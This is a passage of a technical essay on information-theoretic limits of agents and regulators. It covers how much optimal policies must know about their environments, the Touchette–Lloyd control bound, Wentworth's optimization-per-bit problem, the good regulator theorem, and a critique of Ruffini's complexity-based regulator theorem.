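Some environments have short optimal policies, such as "step towards the goal", but fewer than one in 2^1000 of the environments has an optimal policy that can be written in half the length of its table. A warehouse or a board game is not a typical draw from the uniform prior, because the same action has similar effects in similar states. The result therefore shows that a short optimal policy depends on structure in the environment that the uniform prior almost never produces. It doesn't show that a good warehouse robot needs a program as long as its table.

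An environment with this structure can still be complex as a whole. If the first action is the best one in every state, then "always take the first action" is optimal, even if the environment's exact probabilities follow no pattern.

That policy's program is only a few symbols long, yet by the theorem the policy carries 2,000 bits about its environment, just like every other policy. Both can be true because the observer's 2,000 bits come from learning that this policy, out of 4^1000, is the optimal one. Someone who found the program without knowing it was optimal would learn nothing about the environment from it. The algorithmic mutual information between this policy and its environment is also tiny, since it can't exceed K(π). The averaged bound still holds, because this policy is optimal in only one in 4^1000 environments.

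### How much of the reward depends on these bits?

The theorem requires exact optimality. Harwood and colleagues say it is an open question how much information remains when a policy comes within some margin δ of the best possible reward. A rough calculation suggests that very little could remain in their setting.

Suppose there are 1,000 states, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and four actions. Under the uniform prior, almost every action scatters the agent widely over the states, so the expected next reward is close to 0.5. It varies between actions with a standard deviation of only about 0.009. The best of four actions gives about 0.509 on average, and long-run planning adds little. An agent that always takes the first action has no information about its environment and still earns about 0.500 per step, or 98% of the optimum, so the optimal policy's 2,000 bits add only the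 remaining 2%.

A policy needs n log₂ m bits to get every state exactly right, so summarizing the theorem as "success requires n log₂ m bits" would be misleading. In other environments, wrong choices could reduce performance far more, and even near-optimal policies might have to carry a large part of those bits.

The paper also leaves open what happens when agents have memory, choose at random or see only part of the state, and when rewards depend on actions as well as states. It also doesn't settle whether a similar result holds for algorithmic mutual information, though Grünwald and Vitányi's results mostly answer this for the average over environments. Suppose that all transition probabilities are multiples of some very small fraction, so that ties are rare, and draw an environment uniformly from this finite set. If the reward rule is simple, the distribution has a short program, and the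 average of I_K(Π:X) differs from the Shannon value by at most about twice that program's length. For large n, the average is therefore close to n log₂ m, but this doesn't give a value for any individual environment.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

An environment with 1,000 states and four actions has 3,996,000 free transition probabilities. An optimal policy contains 2,000 bits, or about one bit for every 2,000 probabilities. An agent with one reward only has to know which action is best in each state, and most details of the environment don't affect that. Other goals depend on other details, so an agent that can pursue many goals needs to know more about its environment.

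Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent with enough goals must contain an estimate of every transition probability. Their agent receives a goal as an input and may fail at it fairly often, whereas Harwood and colleagues require an optimal policy for a single reward. Richens and colleagues' result holds for each environment separately, so it needs no prior over environments. It does assume that the agent observes the full state, its policy is deterministic, the transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other.

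They use "world model" to mean an approximation of the transition probabilities with limited error. Other authors use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators and video generators among the term's meanings, and notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world.

The goals in the proof work like bets. Suppose we want to find p, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. The agent must return to s and take action a there N times in all. Before it starts, it must bet on X, the number of times the next state will be s'. One opening action bets that X ≤ k, and a different one bets that X > k. The agent achieves the goal if it completes the N trials and wins the bet.

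The procedure for reading p out of the policy has three steps:

1. Give the agent this goal with k = 0, then k = 1, and so on up to N, and record only its first action each time.
2. Find k*, the smallest k at which the agent bets on "at most k".
3. Estimate p as roughly k*/N.

If p is 0.3 and N is 100, a perfect agent switches at k = 30, the median number of successes. Repeating the procedure for every combination of s, a and s' recovers the whole environment. The agent never has to carry out the trials, because the procedure uses only its opening actions.

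An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much. Let δ be its failure rate, meaning that for each goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It can then bet on "at most k" only if P(X ≤ k) is at least (1 − δ)P(X > k), and a matching condition applies to the other bet. At the switching point, P(X ≤ k*) and P(X ≥ k*) are therefore both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). A version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, then gives

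|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) ),

where p̂ = k*/N is the estimate. For p = 0.3, the largest possible errors are:

| Failure rate δ | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046 | 0.0046 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.0048 |
| 0.9 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |

Even an agent guaranteed only 10% of the best possible chance of success must therefore contain an accurate estimate of the transition probabilities, provided that the guarantee covers long enough goals. The estimate can be poor for rare transitions. With p = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and N = 100, the error can be as large as 0.0033, more than three times p, so the agent might treat the transition as impossible.

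The agent has to place its bet before the first trial, so it can't learn p by trying. The information must already be in its policy when it receives the goal. The theorem doesn't distinguish between information that was in the program from the beginning and information the agent acquired in earlier training. It also doesn't establish that the agent uses the estimate to plan, since a table of correct bets would pass the same test.

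### From three bits to the whole environment

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents with only immediate goals need no world model in their sense. If all actions have the same effects, every policy is optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state. An optimal policy for such goals is therefore compatible with any value of p between 0 and 1. This is consistent with the three-state example, where a policy that looked one step ahead revealed 3 bits. Those bits made some values of the probabilities more likely than others, but didn't exclude any value of any one probability. Harwood and colleagues measure the average change in an observer's beliefs, while Richens and colleagues require a guaranteed limit on the error.

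A policy that handles many goals can carry much more information about its environment than a policy that is optimal for a single reward. Suppose an agent in a three-state world places perfect bets with N = 10,000. The procedure then recovers each of the 12 free numbers to within 0.005, which narrows the space of environments by a factor of at least 2^73. Under a uniform prior, the agent's policy therefore carries at least 73 bits about its environment, and by the averaged bound its program must be at least 73 bits long on average. An optimal policy for a single reward carries 3 bits, so matching this would take at least 25 such policies, each for a different reward. Halving the error adds another 12 bits, one for each free number.

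Neither paper makes this calculation. If the transition probabilities are fractions, the earlier upper bound on an optimal policy's complexity also applies to a perfectly general agent, because the planner can take the goal as an input. Such an agent therefore never needs to be more complex than its environment, up to a constant.

To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues generated one random environment with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps in it. They used a simpler set of goals, which compare a run of successes with a run of failures. With the longest goals, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the least trained agents to 0.031 for the most trained. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But each agent planned with an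 explicit model learned from its training data, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be present and can't show that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

### Random choices and hidden states

A deterministic agent has to commit to one bet, but an agent that chooses at random could hedge. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proves that hedging doesn't hide the environment as long as δ is below ½. Above that limit, the agent can toss a fair coin for every bet, which always gives it at least half the best possible chance of success and reveals nothing about p.

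Below the limit, the estimate comes from the point where the agent starts to favour "at most k". The error still shrinks like 1/√N, but the bound is looser. With p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and N = 100, the bound is about 0.074 instead of 0.048.

Cifuentes also shows that a deterministic agent needs far fewer goals than Richens and colleagues assume. The agent only has to choose well between two alternatives, such as "the next r trials all succeed" and "the next t trials all fail". These have probabilities p^r and (1 − p)^t, so the agent's choices for different r and t show how the two compare. The error then falls in proportion to (log N)/N, which is faster than 1/√N.

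A guarantee that covers every goal is hard to check in practice. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces it with a limit on the average failure rate over the betting goals, and allows random choices as well. The proof uses the fact that a wrong bet costs little when the two sides are nearly equal and a lot when one side is much likelier. A low average failure rate therefore limits how often the agent can get the clear cases wrong. One choice of constants in his theorem limits the average error to

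1.73/√N + 1.5 δ̄ + O(1/N),

where δ̄ is the average failure rate. With an average failure rate of 2%, the second term is 0.03 however large N becomes. Under the stricter assumption of Richens and colleagues, the whole bound goes to zero.

When the agent can't see the full state, the two extensions reach different conclusions because they consider different goals. Cifuentes proves that the transition probabilities can still be recovered, while Nayebi argues that low failure rates don't imply this without further structure. Cifuentes keeps the goals in terms of the true states, even if the agent can't tell those states apart. The agent needs to know p to place its bet, but it can then move at random until it has completed the trials, since there is no time limit. It may win without ever finding out. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if the agent had to hurry.

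If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an optimal policy may reveal nothing about the environment's transition probabilities. In a world where every state looks the same, every policy produces the same observations, so an agent can be optimal without any information about those probabilities. In less extreme cases, different hidden dynamics can produce identical observations. For goals of this kind, Nayebi therefore proves that a successful agent's memory must distinguish two histories if they imply clearly different predictions about future observations and the agent's tasks test that difference.

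## How much can an agent achieve with each bit it observes?

The theorems about optimal policies concern what an agent must know about the rules of its environment. An agent may also need to know the environment's current state, such as whether a room is too warm or too cold. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit on how much an agent can achieve with this kind of information.

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure what a controller achieves by how much it lowers a system's entropy. A controller that takes a system from many possible starting states to a few final ones lowers its entropy by making it more predictable. Each bit of information about the system allows at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond what is possible without that information, so they call feedback control essentially a "zero sum game".

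Let X be the state before the agent acts, A the action, and X' the state afterwards. Fixed dynamics give the probability of each X' for every combination of X and A. A blind policy chooses A independently of X, so I(X;A) = 0, while a sighted policy lets A depend on X. The theorem is

H(X) − H(X') ≤ B + I(X;A).

The left-hand side is the entropy the agent removes. B is the blind maximum, the most entropy any blind policy could remove from any starting distribution. I(X;A) is the information the agent's action carries about the starting state.

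The theorem needs B because some actions remove entropy without using any information. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, mention the hand brake as an example of blind control. A car's speed could be anything up to 100 km/h before the driver pulls the brake, and the brake reduces it to zero without measuring it.

The opposite case is a coin that the agent can leave alone or turn over. Turning over an unseen coin doesn't make it more predictable, so B = 0. An agent that sees the coin can turn every tail into a head, which removes one bit of entropy from a fair coin and uses one bit of information. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, the coin ends up as tails one time in ten, which leaves 0.469 bits of entropy. The agent has removed 0.531 bits, exactly the information its sensor supplies, so the bound cannot be tightened in general.

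A sensor that is always wrong lets the agent reduce the coin's entropy as much as a perfect one does, because the coin then always ends up as tails. Entropy depends on how predictable the final state is, not on whether anyone wanted that state.

### A sighted policy as a mixture of blind ones

In their 2000 paper, Touchette and Lloyd prove the theorem by treating the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed system whose total entropy cannot change. Their 2004 proof needs only basic facts about entropy:

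1. Consider only the occasions when the agent takes one particular action, a. The state then has the distribution P(x|a), and the agent behaves exactly like a blind policy that always takes a. It therefore removes at most B: H(X|A=a) − H(X'|A=a) ≤ B.
2. Averaging over the actions gives H(X|A) − H(X'|A) ≤ B.
3. Knowing the action cannot make the final state less predictable on average, so H(X') ≥ H(X'|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
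4. Subtract this from H(X). Since H(X) − H(X|A) = I(X;A), the result is the theorem.

Observation helps by sorting the starting states into groups, so the agent can apply a different blind action to each group. Choosing the action at random does not provide this benefit. Touchette and Lloyd also prove that, for any starting distribution, some fixed action removes at least as much entropy as any random mixture of actions.

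### A guessing game with five bits

*Proof Explained*, an online guide to the theorem, works through a game in which a computer secretly draws a string of five bits and the agent guesses it. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it drew. The agent tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

All 32 strings are equally likely, so the starting entropy is five bits. The best a blind agent can do is enter a fixed string other than 00000, such as 11111. Both 00000 and 11111 then lead to the output 00000, which has probability 2/32, so the final entropy is 4.94 bits. An agent that sees the first few bits can copy them and fill in the rest with ones. The table shows how well this works and the minimum I(X;A) that the theorem implies from the entropy removed.

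| Bits seen and used | Final entropy | Entropy removed | Minimum I(X;A) by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The last column is the entropy removed minus B (one bit in this game), or zero if the difference is negative. A fixed guess merges only two strings, the guess itself and 00000. Merging them removes at most one bit of entropy, which happens when they are the only two possible strings and are equally likely.

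The fifth observed bit lowers the final entropy by 2.83 bits. This is consistent with the "zero sum game" because the theorem limits the total reduction, not the reduction at each step. The first four bits together removed much less than four bits of entropy, so the fifth can remove more than one.

Someone who knows the dynamics and watches only the strings before and after could conclude that the four-bit agent uses at least 1.17 bits of information, though it actually uses four. Step 3 of the proof accounts for 1.89 of the missing bits, because it leaves out whatever the final state reveals about the action. If the agent sees 1011 and wrongly guesses 10111, the computer outputs 10110, so the first four bits of the guess can still be read from the output. *Proof Explained* shows that counting this information raises the minimum to 3.06 bits. But counting it requires knowing the agent's actions,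 and anyone who knows those can usually calculate I(X;A) directly.

The other 0.94 bits come from step 1, which allows for every action removing a full bit. After the agent sees 1011, two strings are possible, and after it guesses, two outputs are still possible, 10110 and 00000. The guess merges the two possibilities only if the first four bits are all zeros, which happens one time in 16.

A different starting distribution can reveal more of the information the agent uses. If the computer draws only strings that end in 1, the starting entropy is four bits and the four-bit agent always guesses correctly. It removes all four bits of entropy, so the theorem shows that it uses at least three bits of information.

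Information doesn't guarantee success. An agent that saw all five bits and entered the opposite of each one would always guess wrong and remove no entropy, even though its action would carry five bits of information about the string.

### Why B covers every starting distribution

The theorem would be false if it compared a sighted policy with the best blind policy on the same starting distribution, although that comparison would seem more natural. A reader could easily assume the same starting distribution, because the 2000 paper defines the blind term only as the maximum decrease under open-loop (blind) control, and *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes it in the same way.

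*Proof Explained* demonstrates this with a harsher version of the game. A correct guess still produces 00000, but after a wrong guess the computer outputs one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the computer draws either 11110 or 11111 with equal probability. An agent that sees the last bit always guesses correctly, so it removes one bit of entropy using one bit of information. The best blind policy guesses one of the two strings and is wrong half the time. This raises the entropy from 1 bit to about 3.48 bits, an increase of 2.48 bits. With −2.48 in place of B, the inequality would limit the sighted agent to an entropy reduction of −1.48 bits, but it achieves a reduction of 1 bit.

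Step 1 of the proof explains the failure. Once the agent has seen the last bit, it acts on a distribution with only one possible string, and a blind policy can do well on that distribution even if it does badly on the original one. B must therefore cover every distribution that could remain after an observation. In the harsher game B is zero, and the inequality correctly gives the sighted agent a limit of one bit.

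The harsher game also gives tighter estimates because blind policies achieve little in it. For strings that end in 1, the four-bit agent again removes four bits, and since B = 0, the theorem shows that it must use all four.

### Keeping a chaotic system in place

B can also be negative. In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow at every step, so a controller has to keep taking in information just to stop the entropy from rising. Touchette and Lloyd test this on the logistic map, which turns a number x between 0 and 1 into rx(1 − x). Their controller makes small changes to r, in proportion to the measured distance between x and a target, to keep x close to that target.

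For one of the targets, r is about 3.78, and a narrow range of starting points becomes about 1.5 times wider at each step. Under a blind controller, the entropy of x therefore rises by about 0.59 bits per step. A controller with a sensor needs at least that much information per step to keep the entropy from rising, so its sensor must locate x within an interval at most two-thirds as wide as the range in which the controller holds x.

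In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories for each of four targets, the controlled range was always slightly wider than the theoretical minimum when the sensor rounded x to a grid. It was clearly wider than the minimum when the sensor had random noise instead, because the controller then applied different corrections to the same state.

This controller shows that I(X;A) differs from the length of the agent's program. Holding x in place takes about 590 bits of new information for 1,000 steps and about 590,000 bits for a million steps. In both cases the program is the same single line, which multiplies the measured distance by a constant and adjusts r.

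### Expected reward instead of entropy

Entropy does not measure whether the final state is a good one, so we might also want a version of the theorem about reward. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to more general convex cost functions. Expected utility, the average value of the outcome to the agent, is a harder case.

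A commenter under *Proof Explained* tried a formulation by the researcher John Wentworth. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) treats optimising a system as reducing the number of bits needed to describe its state in a fixed code. The best states get the shortest codewords, so shortening the average description is the same as raising expected utility. The commenter found that the theorem keeps its form under this formulation, but the information term is unnecessary because no sighted policy can gain more than the blind maximum.

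This is because expected gain is an average over pairs of a starting state and an action. Some pair (x, a) has the largest gain, and a blind policy achieves that gain every time if the system always starts in x and the policy always takes a. For the 20-bit lock, a blind agent would reach the maximum by entering a fixed code on a lock that happens to have that code. The theorem would then show only that no agent can do better than opening the lock every time. Entropy avoids this problem because a system that always starts in the same state has no entropy to remove.

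Information still helps when the starting distribution is fixed, although a second commenter reported finding no elegant general way to express this. If rewards are never negative, an agent that sees k bits earns, on average, at most 2^k times as much as the best blind policy on the same distribution. The agent has 2^k possible observations. If it responds to one of them with action a, a blind policy that always takes a earns the same reward when that observation occurs and at least zero otherwise. The agent's average reward is therefore at most the sum of the average rewards of 2^k blind policies, none of which earns more than the best one. The lock reaches this limit when the agent has a single attempt, because each digit it sees doubles its chance of opening the lock.

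Here k is the number of digits the agent may see, and the average information it receives cannot be used in place of k. Suppose a display shows the lock's full code one time in 20 and is otherwise blank. The display supplies one bit of information on average, but it raises the chance of opening the lock on the first attempt from about one in a million to about one in 20.

### Can one observed bit unlock many bits of control?

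Wentworth posed a related problem in *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock?* He imagined giving an agent a random goal, and defined its bits of optimisation as the information that the outcome alone provides about that goal. For example, an agent that can reliably produce any of 1,024 outcomes on request has ten bits of optimisation. Wentworth conjectured that each observed bit adds at most one bit of optimisation.

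The conjecture holds for the coin. An agent that can't see the coin has no control over how it lands, while one that can see it can produce heads or tails on request, so observing one bit adds one bit of optimisation.

But a password is a counterexample to the conjecture, as Wentworth concluded after other readers, Yair Halberstadt in particular, had suggested similar ones. Suppose an agent can write a million-bit message only if it also enters a random 50-bit password. A guess has a 1 in 2^50 chance of being right, so an agent that cannot see the password achieves about a billionth of a bit of optimisation on average. An agent that sees it achieves a million bits, or 20,000 for each bit it observed.

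Wentworth then asked what the true upper limit is. His examples suggested to him that one observed bit can roughly double the bits of optimisation. Suppose the environment accepts only even numbers on some days and only odd numbers on others, and replaces any other number with zero. An agent that knows which kind is accepted that day can choose freely among half of all n-bit numbers, which gives it n − 1 bits. Without that knowledge, half the numbers it sends are replaced with zero, and it has only about n/2 bits. Doubling can't be the upper limit in every case, because the coin example went from zero bits to one.

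The password example is consistent with the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. Suppose the correct password erases a store of a million random bits. An agent that sees the 50-bit password removes a million bits of entropy, while one that has to guess removes almost none. B is still a million bits, because it includes the case where the password is always the same and a blind policy happens to enter it. The theorem's limit for an agent with 50 bits of information is therefore 1,000,050 bits. So an observer who sees the store erased cannot use the theorem to infer that the agent knew the password.

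Erasing a store is irreversible, but the basic laws of physics are thought to preserve information. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, the pseudonymous writer dr s (2023) therefore rebuilt the lock in a reversible world, a tape of N bits whose laws are a list of reversible operations. The lock compares two bits and, if they match, swaps the contents of two other regions. A single observed bit can still unlock an unlimited amount of optimization in this world.

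But the agent also has to know how the lock works. In this world, each swapped bit needs its own instruction with four addresses, and each address takes log₂ N bits. On a tape of a million bits, a lock that swaps 1,000 bits takes about 80,000 bits to describe in full, far more than the 1,000 bits it controls. If the addresses follow one another in order, a loop can replace the list, and the description shrinks to about 90 bits. dr s concludes that a little knowledge can have large effects because laws are regular.

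I(X;A) leaves out this knowledge of the laws. In the guessing game, it includes the bits that the agent copies from the computer's string but not the knowledge that the agent should copy them. The agent's program has to contain that knowledge unless the agent can learn it. *Proof Explained* lists a theorem about knowledge of the dynamics as an open problem.

### A version with Kolmogorov complexity

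Another open problem on the list is to prove a similar theorem about a fall in K instead of a fall in entropy. Such a theorem would apply to a single state x and a single action a, without probabilities. The obvious attempt replaces H with K and I(X;A) with I_K(x:a). The blind maximum becomes the largest fall in complexity that any x and a can produce while sharing fewer than ε bits, for some small ε.

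The commenter who had tried expected utility also sketched a counterexample to a naive version of this kind. In it, taking a special action, a₀, in a special state, x₀, produces a very simple string, and any other combination of state and action leaves the state unchanged. The commenter was fairly sure a suitable pair existed but had not worked out the details.

Coin tosses give a counterexample. Let x₀ be a record of 1,000 tosses, a₀ its first 100 tosses, and the simple string 1,000 zeros. The special pair shares about 100 bits, so with ε = 50 it does not count as blind. Every other pair leaves the state unchanged, so the blind maximum is zero. The special pair lowers the complexity of the state from about 1,000 bits to about ten. Under the naive version, it could fall by only about 100 bits, so the naive version is false.

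The counterexample works only because the dynamics f contain all 1,000 tosses and the inequality doesn't count them. Suppose every description may use f without adding to its length. A short program can then find x₀ by searching f for the only state that any action changes. K(x₀|f) is therefore a small constant, and there is almost no complexity left to remove.

With f given, a version of the theorem does hold for deterministic dynamics with finitely many states. Let N be the largest number of states that any single action sends to the same result, and let x' be the result of taking action a in state x. Anyone who knows f, a and x' can list the states that x could have been. There are at most N of them, so log₂ N more bits identify x. Therefore, up to logarithmic terms, K(x|a,f) is at most K(x'|f) + log₂ N, and subtracting both sides from K(x|f) gives

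K(x|f) − K(x'|f) ≤ log₂ N + I_K(x:a|f).

For deterministic dynamics, log₂ N also equals B, the blind maximum in the original theorem. A blind policy achieves it when the starting state is equally likely to be any of N states that one action merges. In the guessing game N is 2, which again gives one bit. If the starting distribution and the policy are both simple, averaging the new inequality over all states recovers the original theorem up to small terms, by Grünwald and Vitányi's results on averages. When the dynamics involve chance, the inequality can fail in individual cases, because a random result may happen to be simple.

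The agent computes its action from its program p and its observations o, so I_K(x:a|f) is at most about K(p) + K(o). If the agent lowers the complexity of the state by more than log₂ N bits, the extra bits must come from its program or its observations. One line of code can be enough if the agent sees what it has to match, as in Hernández-Orallo's copying task. Success at a single step therefore doesn't show that the agent's program is long. This is one reason Ruffini's theorem about regulators, which also uses K, compares the world with the regulator's whole program instead of its separate actions.

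## Does successful regulation show that a regulator carries information about its world?

According to a well-known slogan from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, successful regulation does show this. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that anyone who wants to control a system well has to build a model of it, and that the brain must do the same with its surroundings. Harwood (2024), in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, reports that the paper has been cited over 1,700 times but warns that its claims are misleading.

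Conant and Ashby prove a narrower result than their title suggests. The system is in a state S, drawn from a fixed distribution, and the regulator responds with an action R, possibly chosen at random. Together, S and R determine an outcome Z. The regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy H(Z) as low as possible. Conant and Ashby show that the simplest optimal regulator takes one definite action for each state, and they call this mapping from S to R a model.

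For the proof, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes one that leads to outcome 2. Over all states, outcome 1 has probability 0.3 and outcome 2 has probability 0.2. If the regulator shifts a probability of 0.1 from outcome 2 to outcome 1, the entropy of the outcomes falls by about 0.12 bits, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between actions that lead to the same outcome. Keeping just one of those actions in each state leaves the outcomes unchanged and makes the regulator a mapping from states to actions.

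A mapping can be a very poor model. "Always take the first action" counts as one, although the action then carries no information about S. "Simplest" is also a weak condition, because it only excludes randomness. Suppose there are 1,000 states, each with two equally good actions, and a designer tosses a coin once for each state to choose the action and writes down the results. The regulator that follows this list needs a program of about 1,000 bits, but it never acts at random, so it is as simple as any other by Conant and Ashby's standard. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, and call those "unnecessarily complex".

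Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He points out that their regulator receives the system's whole state, S, as input, so it has nothing to reconstruct. It could copy S to its output and still count as a model.

### Regulators that have to infer the state

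Wentworth's repair gives the regulator an observation X that may leave the system's state S uncertain, and has it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The best action then depends only on P(S|X), the probabilities of the system's states given the observation. For example, if two test results both imply a 30% chance of infection, a doctor faces the same decision after either one. Treating the two cases differently would be needless variation, and an optimal regulator without such variation behaves as if it computed P(S|X) and then discarded X.

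Wentworth wasn't sure whether this also holds for entropy, where decisions for different observations affect each other. For example, two outcomes can each be certain given their own observation and still produce one bit of entropy if they are equally common. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) proves that it does hold. If the regulator randomises between two actions after some observation, the overall distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the two distributions that the definite choices would produce. Entropy is strictly concave, so a mixture of two different distributions, each with some weight, has more entropy than the average of their entropies. At least one definite choice therefore gives lower entropy than randomising, unless both lead to the same distribution. The same argument applies when the regulator acts differently after two observations that imply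 the same P(S|X).

Harwood stresses that these results concern only the regulator's behaviour, not its internal structure. A commenter on his post objects that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything, and doubts that the theorem applies to any practical control system. Harwood replies that the setting is a toy model, and that he is interested in its connection to optimisation, not in building thermostats.

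To show that a model must exist inside the regulator, Wentworth adds a memory. The regulator sees X, stores a summary of it, then loses access to X. A second observation, Y, determines which decision it faces. Suppose a forecaster reads a barometer in the evening and must accept or refuse a bet on rain in the morning. If the bet is always at even odds, the forecaster only needs to remember whether rain is more likely than not, which takes one bit. If the odds can take any value, a 30% chance and a 31% chance call for different decisions at some odds, so the memory has to distinguish them. If the memory must also be as small as possible, it shouldn't distinguish two evenings with the same chance of rain. An optimal memory of minimum size therefore corresponds exactly to P(S|X), with one stored value for each possible set of probabilities.

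The model here is the memory's content, which came from the barometer. Wentworth's theorem sets no minimum length for the program that turns the readings into this content.

### Ruffini's theorem

Ruffini measures the regulator's success with K instead of entropy, so his theorem can address a single regulator in a single world. The world W and the regulator R are deterministic programs that exchange signals for N steps, and the readout is the world's output over those steps. Let x be the readout with the regulator switched on, and y the readout with a null regulator that always sends 0. The regulator's achievement is the drop in complexity,

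Δ = K(y) − K(x),

where every complexity takes N as given. R is a good regulator if Δ is positive, and a large M(W:R) means that it contains a lot of information about the world.

Ruffini's example is a home thermostat, whose world includes the room, the heater, the weather and the schedule of desired temperatures. Suppose we simulate a week with the thermostat on, logging the temperature in whole degrees every minute, and then repeat the same week with the heater off. In the second run the temperature follows the weather, and the log has a complexity of 5,000 bits. The thermostat keeps the temperature in a fairly regular cycle, and the log from that run has a complexity of 500 bits. The difference, Δ, is 4,500 bits.

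The theorem concerns an observer who sees x and asks which pair of programs produced it. Before seeing x, the observer gives every program p a weight of 2^(−l(p)), so each extra bit halves the weight. Let m(x) be the total weight of all programs that print x. By the coding theorem, m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)) to within a constant factor, which means that the shortest program for x always has a fixed share of the total. The proof then has four steps:

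1. A fixed wrapper can run W and R together and print x, so the pair amounts to a program of about K(W,R) bits. By Bayes' rule, its probability given x is its weight divided by m(x), which is at most a constant times 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)).
2. By the definition of mutual information, K(W,R) = K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R). The exponent is therefore K(x) − K(W) − K(R) + M(W:R).
3. The world prints y when it runs with the null regulator, so K(W) is at least K(y), up to a constant. In the example, the world's program must have at least about 5,000 bits. The exponent is therefore at most M(W:R) − Δ − K(R), plus a constant.
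4. K(R) is never negative, so leaving it out can only raise the bound.

The result is

P(W,R | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ).

For the thermostat's log, any particular pair that shares no information has a probability of at most C · 2^(−4,500). Ruffini concludes that the support for the pair halves with every bit by which M(W:R) falls short of Δ.

He then makes the stronger claim that M(W:R) falls short of Δ by k bits or more with probability at most a constant times 2^(−k). If this were true, the regulator would almost certainly share close to Δ bits of information with its world, or more. The claim appears in both Ruffini's October 2025 preprint and the version that the journal *Entropy* published in February 2026.

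The thermostat makes this hard to believe. Its whole program might be "heat below 20 degrees, stop above 22", which takes perhaps 100 bits. Since M(W:R) cannot exceed K(R) by more than a constant, the thermostat can't share anywhere near 4,500 bits with its world.

### An off switch and a recording

A simpler case shows where the stronger claim goes wrong. This criticism of Ruffini's paper is original to this text.

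Suppose a regulator has to silence a machine that emits a million random bits of noise. In one version, the machine has an off switch and emits only zeros if the regulator's first signal is 1. The regulator then needs just enough code to send a 1. In another version, the machine has no switch, but it flips a bit of its noise whenever the regulator sends a 1. This regulator contains a recording of all the noise and sends it back bit by bit, which turns each 1 in the noise into a 0.

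Both regulators produce a million zeros, and with the null regulator both machines emit a million random bits. The table leaves out fixed code.

| | Off switch | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| K(R) | about 0 | about 1,000,000 |
| M(W:R) | about 0 | about 1,000,000 |
| K(W,R) | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Δ | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Exponent in the theorem | about −1,000,000 | about 0 |
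| Exponent if step 4 keeps K(R) | about −1,000,000 | about −1,000,000 |

A joint program needs the noise only once in either case, so by step 1 the two pairs are equally probable, up to a constant factor. But the theorem's bound differs between them by a factor of 2^1,000,000, entirely because step 4 leaves out K(R). Ruffini mentions the sharper bound that keeps K(R), and says that dropping it doesn't change the exponential scaling. But M(W:R) − K(R) is at most a constant, so the sharper bound is at most a constant times 2^(−Δ) for every pair, however much information the pair shares.

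The theorem still holds, because its upper bound is correct even when it is loose. The stronger claim needs more than that, because it concerns the total probability of all the pairs that share little information, and many tiny probabilities can add up to a large one. There are 2^1,000,000 possible noise strings, and each belongs to its own off-switch machine. Given a readout of a million zeros, each of these machines with its regulator has a probability of at least 2^(−1,000,000), up to a constant factor. Their total probability is therefore at least some fixed constant, however long the noise is. According to the stronger claim, this total should be at most about 2^(−1,000,000).

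The stronger claim is therefore false. It is still false if the observer knows how complex the noise was with the regulator off, because nearly all noise strings have nearly the same complexity. Knowing that complexity leaves a fixed share of the off-switch pairs, though it rules out many pairs of other kinds.

More generally, for programs of given lengths, each extra bit of shared information doubles the probability of a single pair but roughly halves the number of possible pairs. Ruffini's appendix makes a similar claim about single programs, that the total probability of all programs k bits longer than the shortest program for x falls like 2^(−k). The probability of each such program falls like 2^(−k), but there can be almost 2^k of them, because a program can contain k bits of padding that it never uses.

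Ruffini acknowledges that a simple readout doesn't prove shared information. In one of his examples, the world multiplies a complicated quantity by the regulator's signal, and the regulator sends 0. In another, the world goes quiet if the regulator's signal begins with a run of zeros. These examples don't contradict his claim about Δ, because the null regulator also sends zeros and would quiet the world too, so Δ is zero. But if the second world is changed to go quiet after a run of ones, Δ becomes as large as in the off-switch case, while M(W:R) stays near zero.

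He also shows that when every change in a regulator's signals changes the readout, a regulator without information about its world will rarely simplify the readout by chance. The machine that needs a recording meets this condition, but a machine with an off switch does not, and a regulator that presses the switch succeeds every time.

### When the regulator must share Δ bits

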